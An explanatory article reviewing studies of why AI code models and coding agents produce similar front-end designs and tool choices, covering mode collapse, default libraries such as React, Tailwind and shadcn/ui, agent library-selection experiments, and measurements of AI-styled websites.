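# Why AI-generated front-end code looks alike: mode collapse and template convergence in code models

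## What it means for a code model to repeat itself

A code model is a language model that writes software, either on its own or inside a product. Many people now use one to make the front end of a website or app, the part that runs in the browser and that visitors see. When they leave the design to the model, the results tend to use the same few technologies and share a look that web designers have come to recognise.

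The request "build a landing page for a bakery" names a kind of page (the one where a visitor first arrives) and a trade. It leaves open the programming language, layout, typeface, colours and method of styling. It also leaves open whether to use a framework, which is ready-made code that sets an application's structure, and whether to take the buttons and cards from a component library, which is a set of ready-made interface parts. The person asking may not know that many of these choices exist.

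A default is a choice the model makes because the request left it open. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in vibe coding, the practice of building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the generated code largely unread. They reviewed 63 papers, blog posts and forum threads and tried six popular tools. They found that first requests are often abstract, so the model fills in the layout, palette, content and technology by assumption. Only one of the six tools, Replit, asked for a fuller description when the request was too short.

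In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) tried to count the good answers to an open request for a single screen, on which a clinic's administrator assigns roles to staff. (All of them work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design.) The request fixed the navigation, colours, type sizes and components, but they could still list 63 defensible screens, or 51 distinct structures after merging those that showed one design at different moments. They then had a language model judge how conventional each decision was. Under the resulting weights, two designers working independently would choose the same structure about 3% of the time. The study did not observe real designers choosing, so the 3% is only as reliable as the weights. The count of 51 does not depend on them, and the bakery request probably allows more structures because it fixes far less.

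### React, Tailwind and shadcn/ui

Three names recur in generated front ends, and they fit together in layers. A browser reads HTML for the content of a page, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behaviour. React is a JavaScript framework. React's *Quick Start* describes an app as a set of components, which are functions that each return a piece of the page, as small as a button or as large as the whole page. A bakery site might define one product card and use it forty times, passing in a different loaf and price each time. React does not prescribe what the card looks like or how the developer attaches the CSS.

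Tailwind CSS controls how a page looks. Ordinarily, a developer invents a class name such as "product-card" and writes styling rules for it in a separate file. With Tailwind, the developer puts ready-made classes in the markup, each of which does one job: `rounded-xl` rounds the corners, `shadow-lg` adds a large shadow, and `text-gray-500` makes the text mid-grey. According to Tailwind CSS's *Styling with utility classes*, the advantage is that the values come from a predefined design system, so the parts of a page match. Developers can still use any other colour or measurement through a special syntax.

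shadcn/ui supplies finished parts, including buttons, cards, menus, tables and several dozen more. It does the job of a component library, though its makers say it "is not a component library" because developers get the source code of each part to edit instead of a closed package. The parts need Tailwind, which shadcn/ui's *Manual Installation* lists as the first thing to add. SheCodes' tutorial *shadcn ui* explains that, once in the project, they work like any other React component. The makers promise "a clean and minimal look without extra work", and most of the narrowing can happen at this layer. Tailwind offers a scale of greys and shadows, but shadcn/ui's parts come with the grey and the shadow already picked, so two developers who both leave the styles alone will have the same button.

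### How a model arrives at a page

A model writes a page one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it then randomly picks one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text.

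The tokens a model samples early in a file constrain the ones it samples later, so a few tokens near the top can determine the framework for the whole page. Once the opening lines import React, code for the rival frameworks Vue and Svelte becomes very unlikely, and even some attribute names change (React uses `className` where plain HTML uses `class`).

Temperature flattens or sharpens the probability distribution before a token is drawn. Raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while lowering it favours the most likely one. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens, as *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* explains. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. If React has a 90% probability, about nine pages in ten will use React even though the sampling is working correctly.

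Raising the temperature can produce more unusual colours, but it also produces broken code, because the setting affects every token, including the many places in a program where only one bracket is correct. Some recent models no longer allow this adjustment. According to AWS's reference pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon's cloud service requires the temperature for these two Anthropic models to be 1.0 or left unset.

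The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text and code, and whatever is common there becomes probable. Preference tuning comes later, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual form in three steps. People compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. A penalty typically keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, which is the model before tuning. Pretraining rewards probabilities that match the data, so an option found in a tenth of comparable cases should get about a tenth of the probability, while preference tuning rewards high scores regardless of how common an option was in the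 data.

### Mode collapse and template convergence

The mode of a distribution is its most common value. Casper and colleagues use "mode collapse" for the loss of variety that follows reinforcement learning. The cause is disputed for code models, so it is safer to use the term only for the pattern of outputs concentrating on a few likely answers when many others would be valid.

Concentration is sometimes desirable. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes" does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times and "no" once. Likewise, the model's safest design may be the best one for a bakery owner who wants a single page. The drawback is that different bakeries get similar pages, which people notice only when they compare many of them.

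Template convergence is a broader term than mode collapse and means that different requests, users or models end in the same structure and look. Shin and colleagues call it design homogenization. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), which tests a method for varying generated web pages, reports that these pages tend to collapse to one look. Template convergence can happen without mode collapse. For example, a model with widely varied outputs would still produce lookalike sites if a product built them all on the same starter template.

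### Three levels of sameness

One can ask a single model for the bakery page fifty times and compare the results. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent with prose in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected a set of fifty answers from each model to each of a hundred open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of these sets, the average similarity was above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests mostly score between 0.1 and 0.2.

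That measure exaggerates the repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. When they tested pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. The same problem applies to web pages. Any two bakery sites will have bread, opening hours and an address, so a similarity score means little without knowing how much two good bakery sites usually differ.

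Sameness across users is harder to notice, because each user sees only one page and it looks custom-made. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) opens with this problem, that output which seems unique to each reader repeats at scale. The users' requests also differ, since one may own a bakery and another a dental practice. Rusia and colleagues come closest to measuring this kind of repetition for interfaces. They wrote 80 pairs of briefs and gave them to 15 current models. The briefs in each pair shared a goal and a type of screen but differed in trade and content. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (wholly distinct), a model's two designs for a pair averaged 0.581, while the human designs averaged 0.902. Several designers made the human set, working from public galleries of examples, so the study compares one model serving everybody with many designers. That is roughly the comparison that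 matters for the web as a whole, but it does not show that a model repeats itself more than a single designer would.

Sameness across models means that a user who switches supplier gets much the same design. In the same benchmark, where higher scores mean greater difference, designs for an identical brief by models from different companies averaged 0.592, against 0.764 for pairs that included a human design. A model can differ from its rivals and still repeat itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the designs least like those of its rivals (0.646), but it also varied its own designs least from trade to trade (0.472). A bakery and a dentist that both used it would get fairly similar pages, unlike those of businesses using other models.

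### Four explanations and what each predicts

Researchers and users have offered four kinds of explanation for this repetition: the model is unable to build anything else, training does not reward variety, the request leaves the choice open, or the choice is already built into the product. More than one can apply to the same page. For example, the product might determine the framework while training determines the colours.

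Missing ability is the easiest explanation to test. A model that lacks the ability will write broken code or return to the usual cards when asked for the bakery page in Svelte, with hand-written CSS and the layout of an old newspaper. Research on poetry hints that sameness need not mean inability. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* covers 1.1 million poems by 16 models, which relied on a small stock of words, openings and rhymes, although every model also produced a long tail of other material. This is only weak evidence about software, because an unusual framework has a syntax to get right, unlike an unusual rhyme.

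A model can also be capable of alternatives that stay hidden when it gives only one answer, as it always does when it writes a landing page. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. There were 36 other comparisons, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%.

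A missing incentive would produce this pattern. In standard reinforcement learning, as *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each answer receives its own reward, which depends on the request and that answer. Suppose a bakery page with a large photograph and a row of cards scores well. The thousandth such page receives the same reward as the first, because the calculation gives no reward for differing from earlier answers. The model also can't see those earlier pages, since a new conversation contains no record of them. It could differ from them only by spreading its probability more widely across possible pages, which training never rewarded.

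When one design scores even slightly higher than the others, a model gets the best average score by producing it every time. The lack of a reward for variety would not favour sameness by itself, since any mixture of two equally scored designs would do equally well, but scores seldom tie. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that a single response is enough to maximise a single score. A penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens this tendency but doesn't remove it, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Orney and colleagues change the incentive by scoring answers in groups. They multiply a group's average reward by the variety of its strategies, so a wrong answer can earn credit for being different. They tested this on mathematics and other reasoning problems, where checking an answer is easier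 than judging a web page.

If a code model repeats itself because it lacks an incentive to vary its output, it can build a newspaper page in Svelte when asked for one, but a hundred plain requests for a bakery page will still produce similar results.

According to the open-request explanation, designs look alike because the person asking gives too little detail, and adding detail is enough to fix the problem. Two systems support this. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which generates websites for training other AI agents, overcomes the models' similar styles by giving them a screenshot of a real site to follow. In *Generative UI* (2026), researchers rewrote a short section on style in the model's instructions to specify colours and fonts, and the pages followed, down to the icons. But the missing-incentive explanation predicts the same successes, since in both cases someone else made the design choices.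 The two explanations differ in what they predict for details that describe the business but not the design, such as the bakery's name, its street and what it sells. If too little detail were the whole problem, adding these should be enough to make the designs differ. The paired briefs of Rusia and colleagues changed details of this kind, and the models' designs changed much less than the human ones. Those briefs varied the content but not the amount of it, so a much longer description might do better.

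The product-constraint explanation places the cause outside the model, in hidden instructions, starter templates and a limited environment for running code. If this explanation is right, the model's output should vary more when it is called directly through its maker's API, without these additions. Product constraints also complicate the test of ability. The tools that Shin and colleagues tried default to plain web code or React components, depending on the platform. They produce something else only if the user names it and the platform has the compiler. A product without Svelte's compiler will fail a request for Svelte however well the model writes it, so a tester who saw only the product would wrongly blame the model.

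The benchmark by Rusia and colleagues comes fairly close to the bare condition. Every model received the same wrapper, which asked for one self-contained HTML file and barred outside frameworks unless the task allowed them. The pages still resembled one another in layout and colour, even though the models generally could not use React, Tailwind or shadcn/ui. Products and libraries therefore cannot fully explain the shared look. They may still explain much of the shared technology, but a test that barred frameworks could not measure that.

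## Experiments that let the model choose languages, libraries and frameworks

The simplest way to find a model's defaults is to describe a job without naming any tool, ask for the code many times and count which tools the model picks. Researchers have done this mostly for programming languages and for libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing charts or querying a database. Few of these experiments concern web pages directly, but they show how narrow the range of technologies becomes when the model is free to choose.

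### Eight models called directly

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers called each model through an API, in a fresh session, with its default sampling settings and no hidden instructions, so the constraints of a coding product can't explain their findings.

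Their first experiment used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with a reference solution for each task. They excluded any task whose description named a library from its solution, and they collected three answers per task. All eight models relied heavily on the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. In 35% to 45% of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, depending on the model, the reference solution did not use it.

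The prompt told the models to import at least one outside library, which could have inflated these figures. The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the models with softer wording and with no such instruction, and the same few libraries dominated. Only an instruction to stay within Python's standard library reduced their use much. Calling the extra NumPy use "needless" is a little strong, because a reference solution is one good answer among several. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across the whole set, which the researchers also see as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions for the same tasks use 34, so that range looks about right for the work.

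The evidence of narrowing is stronger where the request is more open. Twist and colleagues asked each of eight models a hundred times for the initial Python code of five kinds of project. For a database project, all eight used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of their answers, and for a web scraper all eight used BeautifulSoup and Requests every time. For a web server, six of the eight used Flask in at least 98% of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception, using the newer FastAPI in 48% of answers and Flask in 39%. The researchers could list four or five workable libraries for each of these jobs.

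When the request named no programming language, Python appeared in 90% to 97% of benchmark tasks, depending on the model. The exception was a set of tasks whose descriptions came from comments in Java programs. None of the descriptions mentioned Java, but both Claude models answered in Java more often than in Python. A default can evidently change with the kind of task, or even with its wording.

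The researchers then picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react with very little delay. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). JavaScript led in 8. Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs, never appeared. Five of the eight models wrote the trading platform in Python all 100 times.

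The project closest to front-end work was a cross-platform application with a graphical interface, and the models chose different languages for it. GPT-4o-mini mostly used JavaScript (72% of answers), Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly used Python (81%), and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder always used Dart, the language of Google's Flutter toolkit. Across all the project starts, the models agreed less about libraries than they did on the benchmark tasks. Every pair of models ranked libraries in a significantly similar order on the benchmark tasks, but only 16% of the comparisons on project starts showed a significant correlation. Some of that drop is statistical, because a model that uses only one or two tools for a project leaves little to rank.

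Twist and colleagues also varied the temperature of two models from 0 to 1.5. This did not change the variety of languages Qwen-2.5-Coder used, and it changed GPT-4o-mini's only slightly. At the highest setting, GPT-4o-mini's share of Python for the trading platform fell from 100% to 65%, but only 1% of the answers used another language. The rest had no code that the researchers' software could identify.

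### Recommending one language and writing another

To test whether the models used Python because they ranked it as the best choice, Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project. The top-ranked language was the one the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models ranked C++ first, but none of them wrote most of its answers in C++.

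Asking a model to recommend a language is not quite the same as asking it for "initial code", since a developer might recommend C++ for a finished trading platform but sketch the first version in Python. A follow-up experiment makes this a less convincing explanation for the mismatch. The researchers added one sentence to the original request, telling the model to think step by step about the language, double-check its choice, or list the best languages before starting. None of these sentences named a language or added information about the project. For the two models tested, the top-ranked language was the most used in 3 of 10 combinations without the extra sentence and in 23 of 30 with it. GPT-4o-mini had written every trading platform in Python, but wrote every one in C++ after listing its options.

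This weakens two of the four explanations. Missing ability can't fully explain the model's choices if it produces C++ as soon as it has considered the options, though nobody checked whether that C++ worked. Too little detail can't fully explain them either, because the project description stayed the same. The extra sentence made the model state its view of the options before writing the code, so that view could influence the tokens that followed. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so the gap between advice and code may be smaller for them than for the models of 2024.

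However, a better choice is not necessarily a more varied one. The list-first prompt changed the language for the trading platform from Python every time to C++ every time. Choices became more varied for only some projects. For a parallel processing library, the same prompt changed the results from 99% Python to 61% Rust and 37% C++. Both changes should satisfy someone who wants a suitable tool, but only the second should satisfy someone who wants different users to get different results.

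Editing a model's internal activations can also shift its choice of language or library without retraining, which suggests that the preference is an adjustable default rather than a gap in knowledge. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied three open-weight code models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and edit. They took the average difference between a model's activations for two competing languages or libraries and added it back in while the model was writing. Under neutral prompts, this moved the code substantially towards the chosen language or library. It often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

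### Claude Code in projects that already exist

A coding agent is a code model that edits files, installs packages and runs commands by itself. When a user asks an agent to "add a component library", it may install one before the user has compared any, so its default choice affects the project more directly than a suggestion in a chat window would.

The largest set of experiments on agents' choices comes from Amplifying, a research company. Its February report, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), covers Anthropic's coding agent. Ong and Vikati prepared four small projects: a web application in Next.js (a framework built on React), a plain React application, a Python server and a command-line tool. They wrote 100 prompts, five for each of 20 kinds of tool, without naming any specific tool. Typical prompts were "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should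 i use". For each project, three Claude models answered every suitable prompt three times, giving 2,430 responses. The researchers reset the project's files between prompts. A separate copy of Claude Code read every response and was able to identify the main tool in 85% of them.

The front-end picks matched the familiar stack. shadcn/ui took 64 of the 71 identifiable picks for interface components (90%), and Tailwind took 52 of 76 for styling (68%). Amplifying reran the same prompts on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and published the results in July as *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The table compares the three earlier models, taken together, with Fable 5 alone. State management means keeping track of the data an application holds while it runs.

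| Job | Three models, February | Fable 5, July | An older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface components | shadcn/ui 90% | shadcn/ui 52%, Mantine 48% | Material UI: no picks in July |
| Styling | Tailwind 68% | Tailwind 63% | Sass: almost no picks in February |
| State management | Zustand 65% | TanStack Query 53%, Zustand 47% | Redux: no picks in either |
| Testing | Vitest 59% | Vitest 59% | Jest: 4%, then none |

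The pooled share of shadcn/ui fell from 90% to 52% because the newer model, Fable 5, changed its default in one of the two projects, not because its answers varied more within each project. It chose shadcn/ui in all 11 identifiable answers for the Next.js project and Mantine, a rival component library, in all 10 for the plain React project. A hundred people who start from the same kind of React application would probably still get the same library as each other from Fable 5, but it would now be Mantine.

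Mantine may be less work in that project because it includes its own styles, while shadcn/ui needs Tailwind to be set up first. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui for the same application.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. The 71 component picks in February came from five phrasings in two React projects, repeated across runs and models, so they are much better evidence about those two projects than about React applications in general. Ong and Vikati give a range of 81% to 95% for shadcn/ui's share, but they calculate it as if the answers were independent. The percentages leave out responses with no clear pick. When all 90 responses to the component prompts are counted, shadcn/ui's share is 71%.

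Some prompts ask the agent to do something ("add user authentication") and others ask for advice ("what should i use"), but the extraction step records one main tool for both. Twist and colleagues found that, at least in older models, the advice only weakly predicted the code. An agent that recommends shadcn/ui might therefore not install it quite as often.

### More code written from scratch

The other large change was that the agent more often wrote code from scratch instead of using an outside tool. Such code made up 12% of picks in February, compared with 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The rise was steepest for small jobs. When asked to add caching (keeping recent results in memory to avoid recomputing them), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own version, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases.

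The extraction is least reliable for this category because unclear answers can be misclassified as "wrote it from scratch". Ong and Vikati read 50 such cases from February by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine. An error of that size would not produce a near-doubling between generations unless the extraction had also changed.

Amplifying attributes the increase to the models' growing ability to replace thin tools with a little code. Some of Fable 5's stated reasons were more practical. In one case it built its own login system because the outside service "needs an account and API keys only you can create". An agent working alone can't sign up for such services, so it favours options it can set up without help. This obstacle hardly applies to component libraries, which are free packages that the agent can install with a command.

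The styling picks are the ones relevant to how websites look, and they changed only slightly. Fable 5 wrote its own styles in 7 of 30 picks, compared with 13 of 76 for the earlier models. Hand-written code can still produce similar designs, as the lookalike pages in the benchmark by Rusia and colleagues showed.

### Older tools lose, and sibling models disagree

Amplifying's results are evidence against the theory that a model simply picks whatever appears most often in published material. Redux was for years the usual choice for managing state in React. The models mentioned it 23 times in February but chose it in none of the 88 identifiable answers. In July, Fable 5 named Material UI, one of the oldest React component libraries, in 62% of its answers about components but never picked it. So the models had learned about these tools but ranked them below newer ones.

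Twist and colleagues report the opposite tendency. In their data, the older Flask beat FastAPI by 88% to 9%, and Polars, a newer rival to pandas that was gaining GitHub stars about twice as fast, did not appear at all. This is probably due in part to their models being one to four years older than Fable 5. But a tool's age is a poor predictor of what the models choose in either study. Twist and colleagues' models preferred Dask, from 2015, to Celery, from 2009, for distributed computing, which spreads a job over several machines. Amplifying's agents still use pytest for every Python testing question and PostgreSQL for most databases, and neither tool is new.

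Frequency could still explain these results if what matters is how often a tool appears in projects like the one the model is working on. In recent Next.js projects written in TypeScript, shadcn/ui, Tailwind and Vitest may be common even if Redux and Jest are more common over the whole history of the web. One of the test projects used the build tool Vite, for which Vitest was made. Express, another long-established tool, was almost never picked, but the test projects had little need for it because Next.js has its own way of doing the same job and the Python project already had FastAPI.

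Models with training data of the same age can also choose different tools. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both have training data that runs to January 2026. Amplifying found that, on 248 shared prompts, they agreed 95% of the time on whether to use an outside tool and 80% of the time on which one. With three runs per prompt, some of the disagreement is bound to be chance, but some clearly isn't. For switching features on and off, Fable 5 chose the service PostHog in all nine answers, while Opus 4.8 split its nine among three services.

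In an even sharper case from the earlier generation, Amplifying found that Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time as the library that connects a JavaScript application to its database. Opus 4.5 picked the newer Drizzle 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6 picked it every time. Amplifying calls this a shift towards recent tools, but newer data can't be the reason, because it reports the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models.

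The comparison shows that a company can change a default completely from one model to the next, whether or not it means to. Amplifying also concludes that the training data does not fix a model's choice of brand, and tells tool makers that they can still get models to choose their products. The conclusion about training data goes too far, because a cutoff is only the date of the newest material. Two models with the same cutoff may have learned from different collections, or from the same collection in different proportions. They may also have had different preference tuning.

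Amplifying, which gives this advice to tool makers, also sells them benchmarking and a service that tests whether changes to their documentation alter how agents use their tools. It therefore has a commercial reason to present agents' choices as important and open to influence. This is more of a concern for its interpretation than for its counts, some of which are unwelcome to its customers, such as the growing share of jobs for which the agent uses no vendor.

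### How much the project had already decided

None of the four projects can show whether Claude Code would choose React, because two already used it and the other two had no web front end. On the front end, the studies measure which tools an agent adds to a project that already uses React. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that some picks are tautological, like FastAPI for a FastAPI project. In July, the top pick varied by project in 13 of the 20 categories.

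In smaller decisions, a project's existing code can override even a strong default. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave four coding agents choices between ways of writing code that work equally well, such as how to name a true-or-false value or format the fields in a response. One choice was whether a program should find the right function for a request by looking it up in a dictionary. With no relevant example in the project, one agent chose the dictionary 14 times and the others 15 times each. When the existing code did it another way, none of them ever chose the dictionary.

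If the same is true of libraries, the 90% for shadcn/ui could be too low or too high for someone starting from an empty folder. It might be too low because there is no existing code to steer the model away from its default, or too high because there is no React code to make shadcn/ui a candidate.

The closest tests of current agents starting from an empty folder are two studies in which Amplifying asked for whole applications. Dots, an agent from OpenAI, tended to build on OpenAI's own platform instead of outside services. Meta's Muse built servers, databases and sign-in with four different stacks, though it did not finish making the applications publicly accessible. The contrast suggests that when an agent comes with its own place to publish, the product can determine many choices that would otherwise vary. But these studies are mainly about servers and hosting, and they don't establish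 which front-end framework either agent tends to choose. Twist and colleagues did have models start projects from nothing, but the models were much older and only one project needed an interface.

The language of the request also influences the choice. Amplifying put the same questions to two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in the same projects, once in English and once in Chinese, and the choices differed. Amplifying reports that Kimi K3 led a public ranking for front-end code in the week of its release. A translated question should mean the same thing, so the needs of the project can't easily explain the difference, unless one assumes that a Chinese speaker is building for a Chinese market, where different services are common. That assumption is sensible for payments or hosting but less obvious for a testing library.

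### When the popular tool is the right one

Someone who asks which testing framework works best with a project wants the best answer, which may well be the same each time. Twist and colleagues give several reasons to favour popular tools: they are actively maintained, the resulting code is more likely to run, and other developers can read it. On this view, an agent that picks Tailwind in most projects is doing what a competent consultant would do. Ong and Vikati concede that their data can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appeared in training.

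Popular tools may also suit the model itself. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compared five recent models on problems of matched difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Token use varied sharply and consistently with the language. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote programs that failed to compile, and sometimes they worked out a solution in Python first. A user who pays by the token therefore has a reason to let the agent use a language it handles well, even when an expert human would choose another.

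This defence is partly circular. A model handles a tool well because its training data contains many examples of it, and each new project built with that tool adds to the training data for the next model. Twist and colleagues warn that this loop can make a few ecosystems more dominant and newer tools harder to discover. This could happen even if each choice is reasonable for the person who made the request.

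*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of agents' library choices, explains that an even spread is the wrong baseline because it assumes all the candidates are equally suitable, which they rarely are. The planned measures are the share of the most-chosen library at each decision and whether the same library leads across two agents and two programming languages. These describe concentration fairly, but counting picks can't show whether a library deserved its lead, however many prompts are run.

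Some experimental designs can separate habit from suitability. One is to make the options equal by construction, as *Precedent or Intent?* does. If two ways of naming a value work equally well and four agents all pick the same one, suitability in the narrow sense doesn't explain the choice (though following a common convention has some value of its own). Another is to set a requirement that the popular tool fails. Twist and colleagues attempted this with their high-performance projects, but they argued from Python's known properties that it was a poor fit and did not run the programs to show that they were too slow. A front-end experiment could ask for a bakery page that must be smaller than React's own code, so that an agent that still chose React would be following habit.

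A third design changes the circumstances and checks whether the model's choice changes with them. In Amplifying's data on sending email, Fable 5 used the service Resend in 86% of its picks for the Next.js project, which was meant for hosting that can't keep a mail connection open. For the Python server, which can send its own mail, it wrote its own email code 60% of the time. The default changed with a real technical difference between the projects, as a suitable choice should.

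The models chose different component libraries for the same plain React application, given the same questions. Fable 5 installed Mantine, and Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui. If one library is clearly better for that project, one of the models has the wrong default. If they are about equally good, suitability doesn't explain why Fable 5 picked Mantine ten times out of ten.

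## Measurements of finished websites

Researchers have measured how similar finished websites look by searching pages for particular features and by scoring how closely whole pages resemble each other. Counts of tool choices don't show this similarity, because visitors see the page and not the packages behind it.

### Counting the signs of AI design

Descriptions of how AI-generated websites look are mostly similar. The page opens with a banner that has a centred headline in Inter, a plain sans-serif typeface, often over a gradient from indigo to purple. Below it is a row of three identical cards, each with an icon at the top.

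In *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, Krebs tried to count such pages. Show HN is the part of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where members present things they have made. Krebs asked several designers which features they associated with AI and turned the answers into 16 automatic checks. Besides the features above, the checks cover coloured stripes on the edges of cards, small badges above the headline, rows of statistics, permanently dark backgrounds with grey text, and shadcn/ui with its default styling. A program opened each site in a browser and read the page's structure and styles. Krebs chose this method over asking a language model to judge screenshots, so that the same page always gets the same score.

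Of 1,590 recent submissions, 22% had at least four of the features, 32% had two or three, and 46% had one or none. Krebs checked some results manually and estimated false positives at perhaps 5% to 10%. The share of sites with two or more features was 54% in this run, compared with 67% in Krebs's first run on 500 sites, a figure that also circulates. According to *One in Five Show HN Projects Uses 5+ AI Design Clichés*, 21% of the sites in that first run had five or more features and another 46% had two to four.

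Krebs's *design slop report*, which appears to cover the first 500 sites, gives the share of sites with each feature. Gradients were the most common (28.0%), followed by a centred banner in Inter or a similar typeface (23.5%), unmodified shadcn/ui (23.5%), dark mode (20.3%) and a grid of icon cards (20.1%). Only 10.7% of sites used indigo or violet for their buttons and links, probably the most famous sign. The gradient figure may include some purple gradients, since it is not broken down by colour.

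The features tend to occur together. If they occurred independently at these rates, about 5% of sites would have five or more, but in the first run 21% did. A shared source would produce this pattern, whether it was a model that often generates several of the features together or a popular template made by a human designer.

The count measures how common a look is, not how many sites AI made. A page whose designer chose Inter by hand scores the same as one where a model chose it, and an AI-made page in another style scores zero. Krebs also did not report running the checks on Show HN pages from before ChatGPT, which would show how much of the look is new. Krebs remarks that everything back then looked like Bootstrap, a free set of ready-made styles and page parts. The scoring code is public, so someone could run it on archived pages.

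### Has the web turned purple?

HTTP Archive, which regularly crawls millions of websites, does have data from earlier years. For *Generative AI*, a chapter of its 2025 Web Almanac, researchers searched the styles of home pages for Tailwind's indigo, which the framework's own examples once used heavily, and for a violet and a purple that people also associate with AI. According to the chapter's source file, the colours appeared on about 2% of Tailwind sites from the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025. Across all websites, the share using them rose from 0.02–0.03% to about 0.5%, which the researchers attribute mainly to the growth of Tailwind. They found no statistically significant increase in gradients, shadows or the typefaces they checked.

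These results count against the idea that AI has changed the look of the web as a whole. They are weaker evidence about AI-made sites, which were a tiny part of the crawl. The October 2025 crawl contained 315 sites on Lovable's own web addresses, while Lovable, a popular vibe-coding product, reported 100,000 new projects every day. The search also missed colours that developers wrote directly into a page's styles instead of storing as CSS variables, and colours whose lightness differed by even 1% from those it looked for.

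If coding agents install Tailwind by default, as Claude Code did in most of Amplifying's styling picks, AI may have caused some of the Tailwind growth that HTTP Archive offers as an alternative explanation to AI.

Another difficulty is that the look changes. For a small hobby test, *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, dmwyatt asked Claude for ten pages, naming the kind of page but no style, and had three AI models judge each page twice. The font Inter appeared on eight of the ten pages. A centred headline over a gradient came up in only 2 of the 60 judgments, partly because several of the pages were types that have no opening banner, such as dashboards and settings screens. But the pages were still generic, in that all three models agreed that eight of the ten designs could belong to any brand in their category.

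Commenting on Krebs's analysis, the designer Bhargava (2026) describes a newer look in *Analyzing AI slop designs with basic heuristics*. Bhargava lists italic fonts and random scraps of small text as signs that a site was made with Claude Code's "frontend-design" skill, a set of instructions meant to improve its designs. A checklist based on purple and the Inter font would miss many such sites, even if they all looked the same.

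### Scoring resemblance

To measure resemblance without a checklist, researchers take a screenshot of each page and use an image model to convert it into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Images with similar content and structure get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow in space and compares two arrows by the angle between them. Researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

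The Vendi score measures the effective number of different pages in a set. For ten pages, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 10 if they are all completely different. Five copies of one page and five of a completely different page score 2. To calculate the score, one puts the similarity of every pair of pages into a square table and divides each entry by the number of pages. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that show how the variation divides among independent directions.

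Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, used a variant called the order-2 Vendi score to study 73 student-built websites. It works out to a simple formula, where n is the number of pages and s is the similarity of pages i and j:

Vendi score (order 2) = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ²

The score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity, counting each page's similarity of 1 with itself. For ten completely dissimilar pages, the table has 100 entries, of which ten are 1 and ninety are 0. The average is 0.1, so the score is 10.

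### Seventy-three businesses and one recommended tool

The students were taking a graduate course on business uses of AI at the University of Washington. For a graded assignment, each chose a different real business and built a promotional site for it. Boussioux and colleagues analysed 73 businesses of 31 kinds, including taco trucks, a veterinary clinic and an industrial contractor. The assignment strongly recommended Lovable but allowed any AI tool. The students had different content, and they also had a reason to make their sites look different, because the marking scheme rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics".

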